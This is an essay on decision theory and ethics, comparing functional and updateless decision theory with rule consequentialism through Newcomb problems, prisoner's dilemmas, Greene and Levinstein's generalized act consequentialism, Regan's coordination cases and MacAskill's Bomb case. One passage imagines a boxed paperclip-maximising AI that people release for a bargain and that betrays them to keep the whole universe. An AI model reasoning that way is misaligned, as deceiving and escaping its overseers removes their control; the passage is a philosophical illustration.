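Drescher never defines the subjunctive relation exactly. A 2009 review of *Good and Real* on the blog Bayesian Investor accepts his conclusions but objects that he places the relation between correlation and causation without explaining how. The relation behaves so much like causation that the reviewer sees no reason to treat it as more than a correlation unless it is causation, and would rather say that taking one box causes the money to be there. Drescher conceded in his talk that a fully convincing case would require a theory of the relation, and he described the one sketched in the book as a modified form of evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares later partly addressed this by tying subjunctive dependence to shared computation. Their account distinguishes it from mere correlation but doesn't settle what would follow if a computation returned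 a different output from the one it actually returns.

Causal decision theorists can also reject Drescher's appeal to results. He argues that it is suspect to call taking both boxes rational and then lament that being rational has kept one from a fortune. Schwarz accepts this result in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He holds that when the boxes are transparent, taking both guarantees $1,000 more and is rational, even though nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million. Drescher considers a comparison between Newcomb's problem and an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. He replies that the agent, unlike the student, knows about the rigging and can take it into account. This is a good reason to want to be someone who takes one box, but less clearly a reason to leave $1,000 behind once the million is in view, since the causal theorist has also taken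 the rigging into account and sees nothing left to gain from it.

It is also doubtful that an answer to Newcomb's problem carries over to the prisoner's dilemma. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, denies Lewis's claim that they are the same. The incentives certainly differ, since Newcomb's predictor aims to match the agent's choice, while each prisoner would do best by defecting against a cooperator. A player who expects the other to reason the same way therefore has a motive to break the symmetry by thinking one step further. Drescher could reply that deciding to look for a way to defect is itself part of the players' shared reasoning, so a player who starts looking should expect the other to do the same. This seems right for exact twins, but if the players merely resemble each other, one may look for a way to defect when the other does not.

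The connection need not be strong if the payoffs are favourable. Suppose the other player would match one's choice with probability *m*, whichever choice one made, so that *m* = 0.5 means there is no connection at all. Cooperating in Drescher's game is better when

99*m* > *m* + 100(1 − *m*), that is, when *m* is above about 0.505.

With Aomame's payoffs, *m* would have to exceed 5/7, or about 0.71. Using these thresholds requires knowing whether people of ordinary rationality are connected in this way, and Drescher said in 2009 that he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of that question. His own argument uses what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the assumption that all players are perfectly rational and know this about one another.

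Even if Drescher is right about every prisoner's dilemma, much more would be needed to justify morality. Subjunctive reciprocity gives an agent reason to help others only to the extent that it stands to gain from people who reason as it does. Someone too rich and secure ever to need a stranger's help has little to gain. Infants and most animals do not choose by reasoning like ours, so nobody can secure good treatment from them this way. A UDT agent might take into account possible worlds in which it was born poor, if its original probabilities included them. But its concern for the poor would then come from the choice of those probabilities, and a selfish agent might have no reason to choose them.

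### A moral theory that uses FDT

Greene and Levinstein avoid this last difficulty because they don't try to derive morality from self-interest. They begin with a consequentialist account of what is good and take only their method of calculation from FDT. They want to take seriously the question "What if everyone did that?" In 1955 the philosopher Marcus Singer turned this question into the argument that if the consequences of everyone's doing something would be disastrous, no one ought to do it. One of Greene and Levinstein's examples is Molly, who thinks that Stephen would make a better president than Leopold but is tempted to stay at home because one vote is very unlikely to matter. When she asks what would happen if everyone did that, she is wondering how to do her part in this election.

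Their theory is generalized act consequentialism (GAC). An act is right under GAC if its expected consequences are the best available, or at least good enough, as in ordinary act consequentialism. The difference is in how the agent calculates them. A GAC agent solves:

choose *a* to maximise Σ Pr(MyAlg(input) = *a* □→ *s*) *u*(*o*(*a*, *s*)), summing over every state *s*.

Here *o*(*a*, *s*) is the outcome of act *a* in state *s*, and *u* measures how morally good that outcome is. *X* □→ *Y* means "if *X* were true, *Y* would be true", so the probability is the chance that the world would be in state *s* if the agent's algorithm returned *a* on its present input. A causal act consequentialist uses the same formula but replaces "MyAlg(input) = *a*" with the act *a* alone. In Molly's case, other people's votes are part of the state, and some of them may depend on what her algorithm returns.

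EDT would also connect Molly's vote with other people's, but Greene and Levinstein argue that it connects too much. They imagine a gene that protects people from kidney disease and also makes them take vitamins, which themselves do nothing for the kidneys. Being healthy without buying vitamins is worth 10, being ill without buying them is worth 1, and buying them costs 1. If the chance of having the gene is 0.6 for someone who takes vitamins and 0.4 for someone who doesn't, EDT gives

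The expected value is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.4 for taking them and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 for not taking them.

An EDT agent therefore buys useless vitamins. CDT and FDT agents save their money, because the gene does not depend on what they decide. Molly could make a similar mistake if she followed EDT. If Stephen is likely to win only when an economic depression is already on the way, her vote for him is evidence of a depression, so she might stay at home.

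EDT also treats too few choices as connected. If Molly is already certain that Stephen's other supporters will vote, she learns nothing new about them from her own vote, so an EDT agent has no reason to join them. A GAC agent still considers what would happen if her algorithm returned "stay at home", and supposes that similar voters would stay at home too, although she knows they won't. This fits the common wish to do one's part even when others are certain to do theirs. Drescher reasons the same way about the transparent boxes, and anyone who rejects that reasoning there has the same grounds for rejecting it here.

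### Similar agents, colas and children

Real people seldom use exactly the same algorithm, so Greene and Levinstein add a similarity parameter, *sim*, which determines whose choices vary with the agent's and how closely. It can range from a setting where only exact copies of the agent's decision procedure vary with it to one where every decision procedure does. For an intermediate case, suppose Aomame plays against Randolf, who picks at random between CDT and FDT. If he defects whenever he uses CDT and matches her whenever he uses FDT, then cooperating is worth $5 times the chance that he uses FDT, while defecting is worth $1. She should therefore cooperate if that chance is above one in five.

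In Greene and Levinstein's boycott case, Jimmy enjoys a cola made by LexCorp, whose mine exposes local people to dangerous chemicals. LexCorp would stop mining only if a boycott made the mine unprofitable, and mining less would help nobody. If Jimmy is a causal act consequentialist, he reasons that buying one can makes no difference, so he buys it. If he is a GAC agent, he asks what would happen if all similar agents refrained. Suppose there are a million of them, each would lose a drink worth 1 unit, and stopping the mine is worth 10 million units. Refraining is then right if it would raise the chance of stopping the mine by more than ten percentage points. But if *sim* picks out only a handful of people, their refusal would achieve nothing, and Greene and Levinstein accept that Jimmy may buy the cola.

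They also argue that GAC copes better than rule consequentialism with changing conditions. On a beach with few visitors, everyone can feel free to take a pebble home without doing harm. Suppose one generation teaches the next that taking a pebble is fine, and then crowds unexpectedly start to visit. People following the rule will ruin the beach, whereas GAC agents will stop taking pebbles once they learn about the crowds. A more complicated rule could allow for crowds, but complicated rules are harder to teach. This is a problem for theories that rank rules by the effects of teaching them, but not for Harsanyi's theory, in which strategies already assign different actions to "few visitors" and "many visitors", and agents work out for themselves which strategy is best.

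In a more complex case, Umberto is deciding whether to have children. He thinks that about half the population is similar enough to him for their decisions to depend on his. He expects the other half to have one child per person and holds that fixed. If more than a third of the similar half have children, there will be an environmental catastrophe, so GAC can't recommend that all the similar agents have children. Greene and Levinstein suggest that each of them should consider how much they want a child. Umberto should have one only if his desire puts him in the top third.

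This answer is sensible but hard to get from the formula. If the formula varies the choices of the whole similar half together, a recommendation to have children leads to catastrophe, so none of them should. If it varies only the choices of people who want children exactly as much as Umberto does, they may be too few to matter, and he can go ahead however weak his desire. To reach the top-third answer, he has to compare whole functions from strength of desire to action, as a UDT1.1 agent would. Greene and Levinstein mention in a footnote that some coordination problems require a version of FDT that does this, and Umberto's appears to be one of them. "Have a child only if your desire is in the top third" is also effectively a moral rule. They claim to have captured "What if everyone did that?" while judging only acts. That claim therefore seems right for Jimmy's cola, where everyone similar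 should do the same thing, but doubtful where people in different positions should act differently.

### Who sets the similarity parameter?

One of Greene and Levinstein's main complaints about rule consequentialism is that its details are arbitrary. Brad Hooker, for example, evaluates rules by supposing that 90 per cent of people accept them. Yet Greene and Levinstein let the ethicist adjust *sim* to fit moral convictions, and write that the strength of the connection between algorithms will "depend in part on the verdicts one wants the theory to deliver".

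They regard this freedom as a virtue because "everyone" in "What if everyone did that?" is ambiguous. Molly doesn't mind if Leopold's supporters stay at home, so for her "everyone" means people who favour Stephen and face roughly the same inconvenience. Someone else might mean all potential voters. This is a fair account of how people use the question, and *sim* has an obvious meaning, unlike a figure of 90 per cent. But when two people generalise over different groups and reach opposite verdicts, a theory of right action should determine which of them is right, and an adjustable parameter doesn't do that.

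Umberto's case shows what can go wrong when *sim* is too wide. Suppose that everyone who has children has exactly one. The dissimilar half of the population will have a child each, and GAC permits a third of the similar half to do so, which means the catastrophe begins above four children for every six people. If the ethicist now widens *sim* to include everyone, GAC permits two-thirds of all people to have a child, including someone whose desire for one is exactly in the middle, who was not permitted to before. But if the dissimilar half still have one each and two-thirds of the similar half follow the new verdict, there will be five children for every six people. Following GAC would then lead to catastrophe because *sim* included people who did not respond to Umberto's reasoning.

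It would be safer to let the facts determine *sim*, as in FDT, which treats subjunctive dependence as a real feature of the world. The parameter would then be no more arbitrary than any other empirical estimate, although Greene and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to tell when two algorithms are connected. But GAC might then seldom generalise. If most of Stephen's supporters vote out of habit or party loyalty, few of their votes depend on reasoning like Molly's, and she may stay at home after all. An ethicist who wants her to vote regardless can stipulate a wider *sim*, but the probabilities in the formula would then no longer be estimates of what other people would do.

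## Where the parallel breaks down

### Whose good counts

Rule consequentialists rank codes of rules by how good they are for everyone. Hooker, in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, compares two codes for a society of 110,000 people:

| | Welfare of each person in group A (10,000 people) | Welfare of each person in group B (100,000 people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First code | 1 | 10 | 1,010,000 |
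| Second code | 8 | 9 | 980,000 |

A rule utilitarian prefers the first code because its total is higher. A rule consequentialist who gives double weight to the worst off prefers the second, by 1,060,000 to 1,020,000. Neither ranking depends on who is choosing, whereas a selfish FDT agent in group B would prefer the first code only because that code would give it 10 instead of 9.

Defenders of FDT stress that agents who follow it need not be kind, even to one another. Their usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates with another FDT agent if that yields more paperclips. It defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will show the same word whatever the AI does.

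People who hoped to bargain with such an AI could easily end up in the position of the rock. Suppose they have it locked in a box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. They can't tell from its code whether it would keep the bargain, so they put the chance at 50 per cent and release it for an expected quarter of the universe. They would also have released an AI that was certain to betray them, because they couldn't have told the difference. The AI therefore loses nothing by betraying them and keeps the whole universe.

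An FDT agent might still cooperate with rocks if it expected to meet players who cooperate only with agents that do so. With Drescher's payoffs, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets $99 a game. An agent that always defects gets $100 from a rock but only $1 from one of these players, so cooperating is the better policy if they make up more than 1 in 99 of those it expects to meet. But the incentive to cooperate has to match what the agent could gain by defecting. An AI that could gain half a universe by betrayal would cooperate only if it expected to gain at least as much by doing so from players who disapprove of betrayal.

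The simplest remedy is to give the agent impartial goals, as GAC does. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an agent with such goals may not need FDT. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. For a prisoner who cares equally about both sentences, staying silent reduces the total from ten years to two if the twin is silent, and the total is ten years either way if the twin confesses. Even a CDT agent with such concerns has no reason to confess.

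### Whose choices count

Concern for everyone's welfare does not by itself tell people how to coordinate. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, shows this with two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other. The value of the outcome is:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

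If neither pushes, each performs the best act available given what the other does. Both therefore satisfy act utilitarianism, although together they could have achieved 10.

Hooker would ask which code is best for people in general. In his theory, an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere internalised it in each new generation. People who have internalised a code are disposed to follow it, feel guilty when they break it and resent others who do. Hooker takes the overwhelming majority to be 90 per cent rather than 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if everyone accepted and obeyed the code, rules about punishment would be a burden to teach and would do no good, so the best code would leave them out.

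Suppose that many people face Regan's buttons in random pairs, and that the tenth of the population who reject the code never push. If the code requires pushing, both people push in 81 per cent of pairs, neither does in 1 per cent, and only one does in the other 18 per cent. The average value is 8.16, compared with 6 if the code forbids pushing. Whiff should therefore push. But if Whiff knows that this particular Poof rejects the code, pushing reduces the value from 6 to 0.

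Hooker can avoid this result by adding an exception to the rule, so that people must push unless they know that the other person won't. If people can recognise those who reject the code, the average rises to 9.24. He also holds that morality must not require sacrifices for people who could follow the same rule but won't.

Smith (2010), in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, argues that conditional rules of this kind create a fatal problem. In her example, three factories share a river that stays healthy if no more than one of them discharges waste into it. The rule requires each owner to burn the waste, at some expense, if exactly one of the others is discharging, and otherwise to discharge it. All three owners follow the rule if two burn their waste and one discharges it, but also if all three discharge and the river is polluted. Similarly, Whiff and Poof can both follow Hooker's amended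 rule by not pushing, if each knows that the other won't. Supposing that everyone accepts the rule therefore doesn't determine how much good it does. A rule consequentialist could assign probabilities to the different patterns of behavior, but the ranking of codes would then depend on a guess about how people will coordinate.

In Regan's solution, each agent identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then plays their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else behaves. Whiff and Poof push if they identify each other as cooperators. If Poof is not a cooperator and will not push, Whiff does not push either. Regan proves that no theory of the form "do the act which …" can guarantee that its followers, however many there are, will achieve the best results open to them as a group. His theory therefore also requires its followers to use a particular decision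 procedure.

FDT can also make both agents push, but it defines the group differently. If both choices come from the same computation, the only possible outcomes are that both push, which is worth 10, or neither does, which is worth 6, so Whiff pushes. If Poof decides by an unrelated process, Whiff takes Poof's behaviour as given and pushes only if Poof is more than 3/8 likely to push. Harsanyi's rule utilitarians treat the behaviour of non-utilitarians the same way. Regan's group can include a willing cooperator with a completely different mind, but not a selfish agent whose reasoning matches Whiff's.

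Regan's procedure seems circular, because whether Whiff is ready to cooperate depends on whether Poof is, and vice versa. Regan argues that the circularity is harmless. FDT appears to avoid it, because there is a fact about whether two agents run the same computation before either of them chooses. The philosopher William MacAskill denies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is any such fact. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different algorithms if it means "negative". The machinery is the same in either case, so it doesn't determine whether the algorithms are the same.

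A defender of FDT can reply that the description doesn't matter, because anyone who knows what one calculator displays can work out what the other displays. This reply handles the calculators, but it comes close to treating two choices as connected whenever one is evidence of the other. That is EDT's criterion, and FDT is supposed to be more selective. In another of MacAskill's examples, a predictor in Newcomb's problem knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. The agent's choice is then evidence about the prediction, but FDT recommends taking both boxes because the predictor is not running anything like the agent's algorithm.

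### Codes that people must learn

Hooker counts the burden of getting people to internalise a code against its value. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simple code, A, would be worth *n* once people had accepted it, and a more demanding code, B, would be worth *n* + 5. If the burden of teaching is 1 for A and 7 for B, A is better overall, by *n* − 1 to *n* − 2. Hooker imagines teaching each code to children who haven't yet learned any morality. Otherwise, a code that treated women as equals would score worse in a sexist society merely because adults there had more to unlearn.

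UDT1.1 ranks functions only by what would happen if the agent acted on them, so it doesn't penalize a function for having a billion special cases. Regan makes a similar simplification when he assesses moral theories, since he counts the consequences of the acts people choose but not those of the procedure they use to choose them.

Hooker's answer to the collapse objection depends largely on how hard a code is to teach. Suppose a code includes the rule "don't steal", and a case arises in which stealing would do slightly more good. A rule with an exception for that case seems better. The same argument supports an exception in every similar case, until the code requires exactly the acts that act consequentialism requires. In another version of the objection, the best code has only one rule, "maximise the good".

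Hooker replies that people could not learn endless exceptions with reasonable effort, that they would be tempted to see exceptions where there were none, and that others would lose confidence that their property was safe. Teaching everyone to maximise the good would be worse still. People would have to become completely impartial, which might require weakening their attachments until they cared no more about their families and friends than about strangers.

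The best policy in UDT doesn't always match case-by-case calculation, although the collapse objection might seem even stronger against UDT because a policy can have any number of exceptions. The two do recommend the same acts in situations like Dai's urn, which isn't a problem for UDT. In other situations, an exception can lower a policy's expected payoff. In counterfactual mugging, "pay, unless the coin has already landed heads" is just a policy of refusing, and it forfeits the chance of $10,000. Omega's prediction prevents the collapse here, much as other people's expectations do in Harsanyi's account of promises.

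That protection covers only exceptions that others can anticipate. If Omega could not distinguish an agent that always pays from one that refuses on a single day of the year, a selfish agent's best policy would be to refuse on that day. An FDT agent likewise has no reason to keep a promise if nobody could have foreseen the breach and nothing else depends on it. Sowden objected to Harsanyi that the duty to keep a promise should not depend on what other people can work out, and this objection therefore applies to FDT as well. Hooker's code may forbid the secret breach, because a rule simple enough for everyone to learn will also cover some cases in which breaking it would do no harm.

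### The bomb and the charge of rule worship

Critics have accused rule consequentialists of "rule worship", or following the rules even when the result will obviously be disastrous. MacAskill makes a similar complaint against FDT. In his example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but it contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, predicted that it would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. If she had predicted Left, she would not have put a bomb there. She errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

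Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad as burning to death. If the predictor simulates an agent who sees a bomb in Left, the costs are:

| Response to seeing the bomb | Expected cost before looking | Cost once the bomb is in view |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | *D*/10²⁴ | *D* |
| Take Right | About $100 | $100 |

If *D* is a billion dollars, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a quadrillionth of a dollar. Left is the better policy for any *D* below $10²⁶, and an FDT agent takes Left even when it sees the bomb. But once the agent sees the bomb, Right is the better act for any *D* above $100. The policy "take Left unless it contains a bomb" doesn't avoid this conflict, because an agent with that policy takes Right on seeing a bomb, so the predictor almost always puts one there.

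MacAskill argues that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that when one is certain of the situation and of what each act will yield, one should choose the act that yields most. A defender of FDT can answer that, of the agents who would take Left, all but one in a trillion trillion find no bomb there and save $100. Schwarz thinks this is beside the point. He says that once a blackmailer has made a threat, the victim can no longer choose not to be threatened, and he calls FDT's advice in such cases "insane". He also admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. As with Drescher's transparent boxes, the odds are a better reason to be the kind of agent who would take Left than to take Left after finding a bomb in it.

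Rule consequentialists can avoid disastrous results in a way that FDT cannot. Richard Brandt and Hooker both include a rule in the ideal code that requires people to prevent disaster, even if they must break other rules to do so. In Hooker's example, someone may take another person's car without permission if that is the only way to reach a nuclear power plant in time to prevent a catastrophe. This doesn't make the theory collapse into act consequentialism, because the exception does not apply when breaking a rule would do only a little more good. The exception is vague, since a harm bad enough to justify lying may not be bad enough to justify injuring an innocent person. But it depends on the size of the loss the agent faces. FDT multiplies that loss by its original probability, so in the Bomb case it makes an exception only if death is at least as bad as losing $10²⁶.

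Critics of rule consequentialism also ask why anyone who wants good consequences would follow a rule while knowing that breaking it would do more good. Hooker answers with the example of Sue, whose basic moral aim is to do what is impartially defensible. She thinks that acting on impartially justified rules is defensible and that rule consequentialism best explains which rules those are. Because her basic aim is not to maximise the good, she can consistently follow a rule that fails to maximise it. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot easily give this answer, because they judge decision theories mainly by how much utility the agents who follow them obtain.

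GAC sets aside less evidence than UDT does, because Greene and Levinstein calculate expected value from the agent's beliefs at the time of choice. In counterfactual mugging, a GAC agent that has seen heads gives no weight to tails. The coin doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm, so the agent keeps the $100 if the money would do more good in its hands than in Omega's. Current beliefs are less help in the Bomb case, where the contents of Left do depend on the algorithm. To consider taking Left, the agent may have to suppose that the predictor foresaw this choice and put no bomb in the box, even though the agent can see one there.

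### Duty and loyalty

Some supporters of updateless reasoning have tried to explain what an agent could be thinking when it pays Omega or takes Left. One suggestion is to regard a UDT agent as a deontologist, who cares about doing the right act and not about its results. The agent's builder doesn't know how the coin in counterfactual mugging will land, so the builder has an ordinary reason to make the agent pay and gives it a fixed function for scoring acts. When the agent later pays, it cares only about doing the act with the highest score. The original probabilities are just numbers in the scoring function, so the agent need not doubt that the coin landed heads or care about merely possible worlds.

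This interpretation is coherent, but it fits almost any agent. A machine that always takes the first option on a list could also be said to care only about doing what its built-in function scores highest. The interpretation also doesn't give the agent as good a reason as Sue's. Sue can justify her rule to other people even when following it does less good, but the reason for the UDT agent's scoring function belonged to its builder and applied before the coin landed.

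On a more recent proposal, taking Left may be irrational at the moment of choice, but it keeps a commitment one made earlier. Most people would agree that it is useful to be able to commit oneself before meeting a blackmailer who can predict one's response. The proposal is to make a single general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit oneself to. Someone who has made this commitment takes Left much as a person might get up early because they resolved to the night before. This leads to the same choices as FDT without requiring that each choice be rational in itself.

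The proposal gives no reason to anyone who never made the commitment, and a good reason to make a commitment is not always a good reason to keep it. In the Bomb case, nobody else is alive, and the agent who will burn is being loyal to their own past self.
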